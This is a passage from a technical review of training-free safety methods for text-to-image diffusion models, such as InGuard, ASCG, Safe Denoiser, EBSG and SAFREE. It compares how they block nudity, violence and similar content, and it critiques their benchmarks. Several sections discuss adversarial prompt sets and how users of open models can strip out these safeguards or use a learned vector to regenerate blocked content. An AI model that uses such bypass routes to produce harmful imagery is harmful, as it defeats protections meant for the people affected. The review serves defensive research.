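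The detector is ConvNeXt-Base, a standard image classifier with 89 million parameters, which the team adapted to read latents. They first encoded ordinary photographs as latents and trained the detector to reproduce the features that a frozen classifier computes from the photographs themselves. This stage needs no safety labels. They then ran up to 50,000 prompts through the generator and trained the detector to tell whether estimates of the final latent contained pornography, gore or any of five copyrighted characters, such as SpongeBob. Qwen3.7-Plus, a vision-language model, provided the labels. In a manual audit of about 1,000 images, more than 98% of its labels were correct.

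The first stage reduces the number of labelled examples the detector needs. On the generator Z-Image-Turbo, the detector reached an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 90.2% with 5,000 labelled examples. Without the first stage, it needed 20,000 to reach 90.3%.

The detector classifies each image once, after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps. Across five recent open models, Wang and colleagues found that its F1 score was only 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of the same kind of classifier run on finished images. It caught 95.6% of risky images from Z-Image-Turbo and about 91% of those from FLUX.2-klein and InternVL-U. This suggests that a detector trained on a given generator can usually detect explicit content by the halfway point.

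The safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% in InGuard's abstract is for the whole system, including its prompt components, and counts every blocked request as safe, so it shouldn't be read as the detector's accuracy. The detector has to be adapted to each generator, covers only the three kinds of content it was trained on, and leaves the user with no picture when it stops a generation. FlowGuard, another 2026 method, also ends unsafe generations early. InGuard comes from a team at Alibaba, but the paper presents it as a research framework and doesn't claim any Alibaba product uses it.

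### Changing the part of the picture that is unsafe

Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) try to save the picture with Adaptive Spatial Classifier Guidance (*ASCG*). Of the four methods here, only ASCG uses a classifier that reads the noisy latent itself and takes the timestep t as an input.

The classifier trains on 6,000 images, all generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, in four equal classes: everyday things, clothed people, nude people, and clothed people with artificial colour damage. The damaged images have neon blotches and extreme colours like those that excessive guidance produces. Because they form a separate class, pushing an image towards "clothed person" also pushes it away from blotches. The paper mentions no separate labelling step, so the labels presumably come from the prompts. If so, the classifier's only examples of nudity are images that Stable Diffusion generated when prompted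 for it, a limitation it shares with DUO and Co-Erasing.

To find where the nudity is, ASCG uses Grad-CAM, a technique for showing which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. It calculates how strongly each internal feature affects the "nude" score, weights the feature maps accordingly and adds them up, keeping only positive evidence. The average of the resulting map determines whether ASCG acts at a given step. The map itself, after a second threshold, gives a mask m that is 1 at suspicious locations and 0 elsewhere. ASCG then replaces the gradient in the guidance formula with

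$$\big[\lambda_{\text{strong}}\,m + \lambda_{\text{weak}}(1-m)\big]\odot\big[\nabla\log p_\phi(\text{safe}\mid z_t,t) - \lambda_{\text{rep}}\nabla\log p_\phi(\text{nude}\mid z_t,t)\big]$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two location by location. The push is stronger inside the mask, but as long as λ_weak isn't zero, the rest of the picture changes too.

Kil and colleagues set the trigger at 0.1. They standardise the map's average against the training set and convert it to a position on a normal curve, so 0.1 means about 1.3 standard deviations below the training average, not a 10% chance of nudity. If the training average covers all four classes, most harmless latents would trigger the guidance too.

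ASCG's measured success depends on which model grades the images. Kil and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to sort images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into safe, partly nude, fully nude and irrelevant, and counted safe and partly nude images as successes. They also ran NudeNet.

| Prompt set | Successes, original model | Successes, ASCG | Flagged by NudeNet, original model | Flagged by NudeNet, ASCG |
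|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 55.6% | 88.7% | 64.1% | 69.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 21.5% | 83.5% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 22.8% | 59.0% | 94.5% | 87.9% |

On two of the three sets, NudeNet flagged more images with ASCG than without it. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet mistakes swimwear and sports clothes for nudity, and their examples support this. But Qwen3-VL rated only 16% to 41% of ASCG's images as fully safe, compared with 41% to 56% for ESD. Much of ASCG's success therefore comes from turning full nudity into partial nudity.

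ASCG keeps pictures on topic. Between 0.3% and 7.6% of its images were irrelevant to the prompt, whereas the keyword-defined method RECE reached 45.6% on Ring-A-Bell. The mask also seems to help. Guidance succeeded on 64.6% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts when applied everywhere at every step, 74.7% with the mask, and 83.5% with both the mask and the trigger. It is odd that the trigger improved safety, since it can only skip guidance at some steps. Other papers put this test set at 79 prompts, so the trigger's gain would be seven pictures.

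### Borrowing a classifier that already exists

Both of these classifiers need thousands of pictures and a training run for each new kind of content. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. It decodes the one-step estimate of the final picture and passes the result to a frozen general-purpose model, either CLIP or the vision-language model InternVL2.

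With CLIP, the developer supplies a list of M forbidden words, and N ordinary ones for comparison. For nudity, Tan and colleagues used 17 words such as "Pornography" and "Seductive", and took the ordinary words from CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 object classes. If x is CLIP's vector for the picture and y⁺ and y⁻ are its vectors for the two kinds of words, the unsafe score is

$$\ell = \log\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{x\cdot y_m^+/\tau}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{x\cdot y_n^-/\tau}}$$

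where τ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. The exponentials let a single close match dominate, so a picture that strongly resembles one forbidden word gets a high score even if it resembles none of the others. With InternVL2, the program asks whether the image contains revealing nudity or sexual content, and ℓ is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

Words still define the concept, but the method compares them with the image, whereas keyword erasure links them to the prompt. An innocent-looking prompt therefore does not help an attacker if CLIP can recognize what the image shows.

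At each step, the program converts the score ℓ to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−ℓ}). If p is above 0.5, it adds fresh noise to the latent and then subtracts 10p∇ℓ. The multiplier on the gradient therefore jumps from 0 to about 5 as p crosses 0.5, then rises toward 10 as p approaches 1.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this worked well against four fixed sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. The share of images that NudeNet flagged fell from 68–95% to 10–22% with CLIP and to 1–12% with InternVL2. NudeNet was not used for steering, which makes it a fairer measure. The exact figures are less certain, because the CLIP version's rate on UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts is 21.8% in the main results but 7.7% in an appendix that tests the same CLIP model.

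A larger judge doesn't reliably steer better. The InternVL2 version with 4 billion parameters let through more nudity than the one with 2 billion on all four sets. The smallest version, with 1 billion, badly damaged ordinary pictures. Its FID on 1,000 COCO captions was 143, compared with about 75 for the others. Tan and colleagues noticed fine, unnatural textures in some steered images, and suspect that the corrections push the latent off the path the sampler would normally follow.

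### Sending the signal back into the prompt

Na and colleagues offer a way to stay closer to that path. Their method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), also scores the one-step estimate with an existing model, but leaves the latent alone and changes the prompt's vectors c:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0)$$

Here x̂₀ is the decoded estimate, g is a safety score and ρ sets the size of the change. For nudity, g is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for the exposed body parts it detects. For violence, g is the negative CLIP score between the picture and the phrase "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". The generator then takes its next step with the new vectors, and later updates build on them.

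The generator still draws the whole picture, and the classifier only alters what it has been asked for. In terms of the earlier formulas, Na and colleagues show that for small ρ the method adds this term to the latent's gradient:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\big[\,\rho\,\nabla_c g^\top\,\nabla_c\log p(z_t\mid c)\,\big]$$

This favours latents for which the change that makes the prompt safer also makes the latent more likely under the generator. Direct guidance lacks this check and treats g as proportional to the true probability of safety, but an off-the-shelf score may rank images correctly and still have the wrong scale. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a known answer, a wrongly scaled score distorted the results of direct guidance far more than those of STG. On COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, direct guidance for nudity raised FID from 23.22 to 26.90, while STG lowered it to 22.00. The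 CLIP score fell from 31.96 to 29.97 with direct guidance and to 31.14 with STG.

STG acts only in the middle 60% to 80% of the steps, and only when the unsafe score passes a threshold. On nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, it raised the defense success rate from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings. But NudeNet both steers the pictures and grades them here, a weakness similar to the one in DUO's tests. (Na and colleagues also graded the images with a separate classifier as a check.)

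The violence results are better evidence in this respect, because CLIP steered the image generation and GPT-4o graded the results. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, the strictest of three thresholds raised the success rate from 11% to 70% on FLUX, from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. Roughly a quarter to a third of the images were still unsafe. This may be partly because violence is defined by a single phrase, which omits much of what GPT-4o could classify as threatening or distressing.

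### False alarms and running time

Only Wang and colleagues measured how often their classifier interferes with harmless requests. For the other methods, the nearest substitute is the change in FID on everyday captions. The FID scores in the table come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Harmless requests affected | FID on COCO captions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
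| InGuard, latent detector | 5.5% to 9.4% | – | Skips 50% to 56% of steps on blocked requests |
| ASCG | Not reported | 9.96, measured against the original model's images | Not reported |
| Modular Energy Steering, CLIP | Not reported | 20.50 to 20.73 (Stable Diffusion 1.4); 29.04 to 56.26 (Stable Diffusion 3) | 4.0 to 6.7 seconds per image |
| Modular Energy Steering, InternVL2 | Not reported | 20.50 to 21.11 (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 4.0 to 10.3 seconds per image |
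| STG | Not reported | 23.22 to 22.00 | 15.8 to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds per four images |

InGuard as a whole affected 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, a lower rate than its detector alone, even though the system's rate includes everything the detector blocks. This is probably because the system's rate leaves out prompts that were labelled risky but happened to produce a safe picture, and these borderline prompts are the most likely to cause false alarms. The detector's own rate probably includes them, so it is the better guide to how the detector treats people who write suggestive but legitimate prompts.

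ASCG's FID casts doubt on the claim that it acts only when necessary. The score compares ASCG's images with the original model's, and COCO captions rarely lead to nudity, so a method that left harmless pictures alone should change very little. Yet ASCG's score was twice as high as the 4.91 that ESD, which alters the model permanently, scored on the same test. Differences in starting noise could explain part of each score, but not the gap between them if both methods used the same set-up.

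Tan and colleagues describe the damage to Stable Diffusion 3 as slight, though FID almost doubled. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, FID rose from 25.60 to 35.28. These are large increases for captions about kitchens and buses, and they suggest that the 0.5 threshold, or the strength of 10, doesn't transfer well to newer models.

As for speed, InGuard saves steps only on the requests it blocks. Everyone else waits for all the steps plus the classifier, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure the overall delay. STG has to trace its gradient back through the generator to the prompt, which raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes. Running it at half precision cut this to 23 gigabytes and the time to between 14 and 35 seconds, with about the same safety. (The paper attributes the range of times to the threshold, but higher values took longer, which contradicts its own description of the threshold. The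 numbers may really be the share of steps with updates.)

### Using the classifier to train the generator

All four methods leave the generator's weights unchanged, so they are easy to adjust. With Modular Energy Steering, for example, a developer can forbid something new by adding a word to a list. But the generator can still draw everything it could before, and anyone who runs an open model can leave out the classifier, just as they can remove a filter on finished images.

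A developer could instead use the classifier's score as a reward during fine-tuning. The generator would produce pictures, the classifier would score them, and training would make high-scoring pictures more likely. The finished model would need no classifier and would run at its original speed. Tan and colleagues suggest using foundation models to supervise safety fine-tuning for this reason, but leave it to future work. They note that other researchers already use vision-language models to provide rewards or gradients for training image editors.

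DUO comes close to training the generator on a classifier's score, but it uses NudeNet only to accept or reject training pictures. Over thousands of steps of training directly on the score, the generator could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The smallest InternVL2 model ruined ordinary pictures within a single sampling run, so this training would probably need a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in DUO's objective.

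## Using example images during sampling without retraining

Safe Denoiser, introduced in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compares the half-finished picture directly with unsafe example images instead of training a classifier on them. (This is a different team from the one behind PAIR.) A developer can therefore change what counts as unsafe by changing a folder of images, without retraining.

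### Subtracting the unsafe pictures

Safe Denoiser starts from the one-step estimate of the finished picture. In theory, this is the average of all the training pictures that could lie behind the noisy latent z_t, with likelier pictures counting for more. Call it E_data. Now divide the training pictures into safe and unsafe ones, and let u be the probability that the picture behind z_t is unsafe. The overall average is then a mixture of two others:

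$$E_{\text{data}} = (1-u)\,E_{\text{safe}} + u\,E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives the formula that Kim and colleagues prove:

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{data}} + \beta^*\,(E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{u}{1-u}$$

The weight β\* is the odds that the picture is unsafe. If the probability u that it is unsafe is 0.2, then β\* is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose that at one point in the latent the ordinary estimate is 0.50 and the unsafe estimate is 0.80. The safe estimate is then 0.50 + 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.80) = 0.425. In a two-dimensional toy problem, halving the correct weight let some unsafe samples through, while doubling it also removed safe samples close to unsafe ones.

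The generator supplies E_data. For E_unsafe, Safe Denoiser takes a weighted average of N example images x⁽ⁿ⁾:

$$\hat E_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,x^{(n)}, \qquad w_n = \frac{e^{-\|z_t-\alpha_t x^{(n)}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\|z_t-\alpha_t x^{(m)}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}}$$

As before, α_t and σ_t are the amounts of image and noise. An example gets a large weight if adding noise to it could easily have produced the current latent. When there is a lot of noise, many examples get similar weights, so their weighted average is blurry. As the noise decreases, the nearest example gets most of the weight.

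The odds are harder to calculate. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which adapts the method to text generators, points out that the exact denominator would require a comparison with most of the training set at every step. Safe Denoiser therefore keeps only the numerator, the average closeness of z_t to the unsafe examples, and multiplies it by a constant η that the developer tunes. If the result is below a threshold, the sampler makes no correction. It also makes none in the late steps, because subtracting a blend of other pictures then spoils the fine detail.

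The proof covers the exact formula but not the shortcut, which keeps only the numerator and so ignores how close an image is to safe pictures. A clothed person standing in the same pose as a nude example may be close to that example and even closer to thousands of safe pictures. The numerator would then be high even though the true odds of the image being unsafe were low. Closeness is measured as numerical distance between latents, so two nudes with different layouts may be far apart.

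Two tests on generators that take no text suggest that results depend on how well distance between images separates unsafe ones from safe ones. With pictures of Chihuahuas as the unsafe set, the share of images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero when the model was asked for that breed, with some loss of realism and variety. With pictures of women as the unsafe set, the share of women in a portrait generator's output fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%. Distance probably worked poorly here because portraits of men and women have much the same layout.

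### What the examples add to a text filter

For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 515 example images, generated from I2P prompts, that NudeNet had rated as nude. They mostly combined Safe Denoiser with Safe Latent Diffusion or with SAFREE, which finds prompt tokens close to a list of unsafe words and moves their vectors away from those words. The table shows the share of adversarial prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an image that NudeNet classed as nude. It includes Safety-Guided Flow, a 2026 successor to Safe Denoiser by some of the same researchers, with figures from *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026).

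| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| ESD (fine-tuned) | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% |
| RECE (edited weights) | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| Safe Denoiser alone | – | – | 63.3% |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |

The MMA-Diffusion column is the most informative because its prompts avoid explicit words for nudity. On these prompts, the example images alone worked about as well as the text filter alone, and the two together worked better than either. Safe Latent Diffusion alone hardly helped, with 88.1% of attacks succeeding, and 48.1% still succeeded after the example images were added. As in DUO's tests, NudeNet was used both to choose the examples and to grade the results.

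For broader harms, the team used 3,000 example images from all the I2P categories and tested on CoPro, another prompt set covering the same categories. Safe Denoiser alone lowered the average probability that Q16 gave to an image being inappropriate from 0.223 to 0.187. Adding it to SAFREE lowered that average from 0.153 to 0.144, although results for illegal activity and shocking content got slightly worse.

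Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, where they graded images with Qwen3-VL and, as in ASCG's tests, counted partial nudity as a successful attack. Adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE raised the attack success rate from 87.3% to 90.1% on UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts, lowered it from 83.5% to 81.0% on Ring-A-Bell and from 75.4% to 73.5% on MMA-Diffusion, and made no difference on a fourth set. Safety-Guided Flow did a little better, lowering the rate by one to five points on three sets and raising it slightly on the fourth. Kil's team was testing rivals to its own method, and a looser definition of success leaves less room for improvement. Even so, the large gains measured with NudeNet don't seem to hold when a different model grades the images.

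Example images can help remove content that the prompt doesn't mention. In the clearest example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated Munch's *The Scream* when given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", which doesn't name the painting. With four versions of the painting as the unsafe set, Safe Denoiser removed the style and kept Barbie.

### Steering part of the picture toward a safe alternative

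Safe Denoiser pushes the whole latent away from the unsafe examples but does not specify what should replace the unsafe content. Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), by Kil and colleagues, selects a region, identifies which kind of unsafe content is forming there and steers it toward a matching safe alternative.

A developer first writes an exemplar pack that divides a concept into about four sub-concepts, which the paper calls families. For sexual content these are naked bodies, sexual acts, exposed body parts and suggestive poses. Each family has a few unsafe phrases ("naked body"), safe counterparts ("clothed body") and example images. EBSG converts these into CLIP vectors and averages the vectors of each kind within a family. Kil's team had a language model draft the text, then edited it lightly.

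During sampling, EBSG first decides whether to act. It compares two directions, the one in which the user's prompt is moving the latent and the one in which general phrases such as "nudity" would move it:

$$\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t),\;\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big) > \tau$$

Here h is the averaged vector for the general phrases. Once the similarity passes the threshold τ, guidance stays on for the remaining steps. The comparison uses words for the concept but measures their effect on the picture, so an oddly worded prompt can still trigger guidance.

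EBSG then uses the generator's own cross-attention to find the unsafe region. It measures how strongly each location attends to a family's phrases, and separately to the average vector of its example images. Each result is an attention map A, scaled from 0 to 1, which becomes a mask:

$$M = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(A-b)}}$$

where b is another threshold. EBSG keeps the higher of the text and image values at each location and assigns the location to whichever family scores highest. The correction to the noise prediction is

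$$s\sum_f M_f \odot \big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \text{safe}_f) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \text{unsafe}_f)\big]$$

with safe_f and unsafe_f standing for the family's averaged phrases. In a region assigned to "naked body", the sampler moves toward "clothed body" and away from "naked body". Words do all of this steering, and the example images only help to choose the region and the family.

The mask also only partly limits the correction to unsafe regions. For nudity, the text threshold b is 0.10 and the strength s is 20. A location with no attention to the unsafe phrases still gets M = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, so the background receives at least about a quarter of the full correction. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that the background weight isn't zero, but call it small.

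### Results and calibration

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, EBSG's success rate at preventing nudity was between 84.2% and 97.4% on four sets of adversarial prompts, compared with 70.9% to 87.3% for SAFREE and 64.9% to 85.9% for ESD. Qwen3-VL rated EBSG's images fully safe for 67% to 92% of prompts, whereas ASCG often left partial nudity. EBSG changed harmless pictures less than SAFREE did but more than ESD did (FID against the original model's images was 6.31 for EBSG, 8.96 for SAFREE and 4.91 for ESD).

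The unprotected model succeeded on 45.6% of Ring-A-Bell prompts, while the weakest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion succeeded on only 21.5%. This gap is odd because a mild safeguard shouldn't make a model that much worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since three repeated runs of the unprotected model averaged 41.8%. The rows may come from different set-ups.

Kil and colleagues used the 60 prompts that Q16 rated worst in each of the seven I2P categories. The average success rate was 35.0% with no defence, 57.6% with SAFREE and Safe Denoiser, and 73.6% with EBSG. When each method had to handle all seven categories at once, EBSG's rate fell only slightly, to 73.1%, while SAFREE alone dropped from 54.5% to 41.9%. EBSG was weaker in some categories. Only 10% of its self-harm images were fully safe, with another 48.3% partly safe, and 38.3% of its images for illegal activity were irrelevant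 to that category.

The example images matter for some categories and not for others:

| I2P category | Text and images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Violence | 88.3% | 71.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Hate | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Harassment | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| Average of all seven | 73.6% | 65.0% |

Example images help most when a harmful scene has no obvious words to describe it. They add nothing for sexual content, the category that most research on visual definitions uses. Few images are needed. For hate, the rate rose from 61.7% with one image per family to 65.0% with eight, a difference of two generated pictures across 60 prompts, and adding more images did not raise it further.

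The results depend heavily on calibration. The team tuned the strength and thresholds separately for each category on small held-out sets, and using one shared configuration instead lowered the average from 73.6% to 66.0%. Each new generator also needs its own tuning, since the strengths that worked were between 7.5 and 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but between 0.75 and 3 on FLUX.1-dev. The results depend less on the packs, and using just the name of each family as its only unsafe phrase still gave 71.0%.

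These figures rely on Qwen3-VL's judgements. Kil and colleagues found that these matched the answers of 20 volunteers on 82.6% of 328 images, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content. The grading scheme is stricter than NudeNet in one useful way, because it counts a picture with no person in it as a failure when the prompt is a nudity prompt. But it doesn't check whether the picture matches the rest of the prompt. The paper's stated limits include the work needed to build and calibrate packs, gaps in what a pack covers, and slow sampling.

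### Guiding a model that no longer responds to the words

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that adding guidance during sampling often helped very little when the model had already been fine-tuned with DUO, although a developer might expect the combination to give the best protection.

The reason lies in what Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts during sampling, a multiple of

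$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

where c_n stands for a list of unsafe words. In the original model, this difference points toward nudity. After DUO's training, the same words no longer lead to nudity, so the difference has little to do with what the sampler needs to avoid. If the words now produce clothed people, subtracting it could even push the picture the wrong way.

Shin and colleagues replace the words with a vector learned from images. They generated nude pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the 77 that NudeNet was most confident about. With the DUO model's weights frozen, they then searched for the prompt vector that best helps the model to denoise those pictures:

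$$c_* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Shin's team uses the Concept Inversion attack as a defence by steering image generation away from c\* instead of putting c\* in a prompt. The search takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

The table shows defense success rates on 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity. A higher β means gentler DUO training.

| DUO setting | DUO alone | Safe Latent Diffusion, words | Safe Latent Diffusion, vector | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, vector |
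|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| β = 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| β = 1000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| β = 2000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 56.8% | 94.7% |

The vector made a large difference wherever DUO left room for improvement, but it also changed the pictures more. At β = 1000, similarity to the original model's images (1 − LPIPS) fell from 0.77 to 0.63 when Safe Latent Diffusion used the vector. The gain for nudity looks smaller when both blocking and similarity are considered. Gentle DUO training (β = 2000) with the vector blocked 93.7% at a similarity of 0.71. DUO alone at β = 500 did almost as well without any guidance, blocking 92.6% at 0.70. For nudity, the vector mainly makes it possible to block more than 93%.

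It helps more with violence. On 150 I2P prompts, DUO alone at β = 500 blocked 75.3% with a similarity of 0.63. The gentler β = 2000 model, combined with Safe Latent Diffusion and the vector, blocked 76.0% with a similarity of 0.79.

At β = 2000, ordinary negative prompts raised the success rate for violence from 18.7% to 58.0%, so "ineffective" is too strong a word for them. The increase fits the explanation, since a model with so little training against violence should still respond to the words. But DUO alone at β = 1000 did about as well on both measures, so the developer could have trained the model a little harder instead.

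### How these methods compare with fine-tuning

The main advantage of working at sampling time is that developers can easily change the concept later. For a new concept, Safe Denoiser needs new images and EBSG needs a new pack. Both also need their settings adjusted, but neither needs training. Kil's team wrote packs for four commercial brands, including Nike and BMW, and EBSG suppressed the brands in 98.3% of images. The defensive vector needs a new set of harmful images and another 15-minute search, although a vector from one DUO model also worked well on DUO models trained at other settings. Developers can also revise DUO's fine-tuning, because DUO stores its changes in a small adapter that can be removed or retrained.

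Fine-tuning is better for speed because the finished model runs as fast as the original. Safe Denoiser adds only 0.02 seconds to 3.18 seconds per image with 515 examples, and 0.07 seconds to SAFREE's time with 3,000. EBSG is much slower because it runs the U-Net about eleven times per step. On an older card, it took 14.0 seconds per image, compared with 2.6 for the unprotected model and about 9 for SAFREE with or without Safe Denoiser. At that rate, an hour of fine-tuning on the same card would save time overall after about 320 images. EBSG can make up the time by taking fewer steps, but its average success rate on the I2P categories then falls to 60.8%, below the 64.8% of TRCE, a fine-tuned method that runs at full speed. However, fine-tuning with images doesn't guarantee a good result. In the same test, Co-Erasing scored 34.5%, no better than the unprotected model.

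Third, the protection depends on who runs the model. If a company hosts it and users can only send prompts, guidance during sampling can be strong protection. Kil and colleagues added noise to EBSG's sampling, made 24 attempts per Ring-A-Bell prompt and selected the image that looked most like nudity. Only one of the 79 selected images showed full nudity. But EBSG was running throughout the test, and anyone who controls the sampling code can leave it out, just as they can leave out a classifier.

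Fine-tuned weights have no separate safeguard to delete, but a user can retrain them or search for a vector that brings the concept back. Shin's results show that DUO models still respond to such vectors, at least enough for the vectors to be useful for guidance. When the team gave one to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a prompt, the model produced a harmful image, so a developer who distributes the vector as a safeguard also gives users a way to generate harmful images.

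Combining the two approaches can also mislead developers of open models. With the guidance vector in place, DUO training at β = 2000 looks like a good choice because it blocks about 94% of the nudity prompts and preserves ordinary pictures well. But users of an open model can remove the vector, and the model then blocks only 44% of those prompts.

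## Marking unsafe regions in an embedding space

The vector that Shin and colleagues learned from nude pictures is a single point in the space of prompt vectors. A safeguard can also mark a region of that space, then block any prompt whose vector falls inside it or move the vector out before the generator uses it. Both options take little computation, but they work only if the text encoder places unsafe requests inside the marked region.

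### What a region looks like

The simplest way to mark a region is with a direction. A developer subtracts the average vector of some safe phrases from the average vector of matching unsafe ones, then scales the result to length one to get a vector u. The dot product p·u measures how far a prompt vector p extends in the unsafe direction, and the region contains every p for which p·u exceeds some threshold.

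One direction may not cover both naked bodies and sexual acts, so some methods combine several into a subspace. If the columns of a matrix C are the vectors of several unsafe phrases, then

$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

extracts the part of any vector that a mixture of those phrases can reproduce. The remainder, (I − P_C)p, is at right angles to all of them.

A cluster is a group of unsafe vectors that lie close together. Its centre, called a prototype, represents the whole group. A prompt counts as unsafe if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the prototype. A classifier can also learn a boundary of almost any shape from labelled examples.

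Real prompt vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, but a made-up example with two is enough to show how this works. Suppose a keyword list contains only the word "naked", whose vector points along u = (0.8, 0.6). A user types "wearing nothing at all", which the encoder places at p = (1, 2). None of these words is on the list, but the unsafe component is large:

$$p\cdot u = 1\times 0.8 + 2\times 0.6 = 2$$

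The length of p is about 2.24, so its cosine similarity to u is 2/2.24, or 0.89. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would catch the phrase. A safeguard that alters prompts would instead subtract the unsafe component:

$$p - 2u = (1-1.6,\; 2-1.2) = (-0.6,\; 0.8)$$

The new vector has no unsafe component, and the generator still receives the rest of the phrase.

Suppose the encoder places "japanese body" at q = (−0.5, 1). Its unsafe component is only 0.2 and its similarity to u is 0.18, so the detector misses it. Projection moves it only to (−0.66, 0.88), so the generator receives nearly the same vector. Stable Diffusion often drew nudes for this prompt, but the text encoder need not place the phrase near "naked".

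### Building a subspace from unsafe words

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, build their subspace from phrases such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". They change only the words that seem responsible for the unsafe meaning. For each token i, SAFREE averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures how much of this average lies outside the subspace:

$$d_i = \|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\|$$

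If the rest of the prompt is further from the subspace without a word, that word was probably pulling it closer. SAFREE flags a token when its d_i is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens, and replaces its vector with

$$P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p_i$$

Here P_I projects onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, which keeps the result close to the original prompt. But this second projection can bring back some of what the first removed. In the example above, subtracting the unsafe component left (−0.6, 0.8). If the prompt's own space were the vertical axis, projecting onto it would give (0, 0.8), whose unsafe component is 0.48.

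SAFREE also adjusts how many denoising steps use the altered vectors. With the paper's settings, the formula can only give a number between 5 and 9, so the adjustment is small.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 83.1% to 11.4%. It reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks, whose prompts avoid explicit words, only from 95.7% to 58.5%. This fits the example, since a subspace of explicit words covers other wording only if the encoder places that wording nearby.

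Most of the protection comes from finding the right tokens. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with blank ones, 51.2% of MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded, compared with 59.7% when they used projection alone. Projection mainly helps preserve the picture, and it gave a slightly better FID (36.5 versus 37.6).

SAGE, the component of *InGuard* that alters prompts, builds on SAFREE. It first projects onto the prompt's own space and then removes the unsafe part, so the fully projected vector contains none of it. It also replaces SAFREE's yes-or-no decision about each token with a gradual one, and uses only the terms for the risk that a separate classifier has found. Its 34 terms for pornography, gore and copyrighted characters are in English and Chinese, but a term in one language may not cover prompts in another.

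In the *InGuard* tests on five recent models, SAGE turned 30% to 68% of unsafe images into safe ones, depending on the model, while SAFREE did so for 21% to 58%. Even with SAGE, 32% to 70% of these images remained unsafe.

### Learning to match prompts with concepts

Long prompts are hard to compare with a short phrase because most of their words have nothing to do with it. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to pick out the relevant words. The network uses cross-attention, with queries from a concept such as "murder" and keys and values from the prompt. It produces a vector h_p for the prompt and a vector h_c for the concept. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if h_p and h_c are close enough for any concept on a blacklist.

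For training, a language model writes an unsafe prompt for each concept ("a man gets murdered") and a safe version that changes as little as possible ("a man gets kissed"). The network then learns with a contrastive loss, which in its standard form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{h_c\cdot h_{\text{unsafe}}/\tau}}{e^{h_c\cdot h_{\text{unsafe}}/\tau}+\sum_n e^{h_c\cdot h_n/\tau}}$$

Here τ is a constant, and the sum covers the safe prompts and the unsafe prompts for other concepts. The loss falls as the concept's vector moves closer to its own unsafe prompt and away from the rest.

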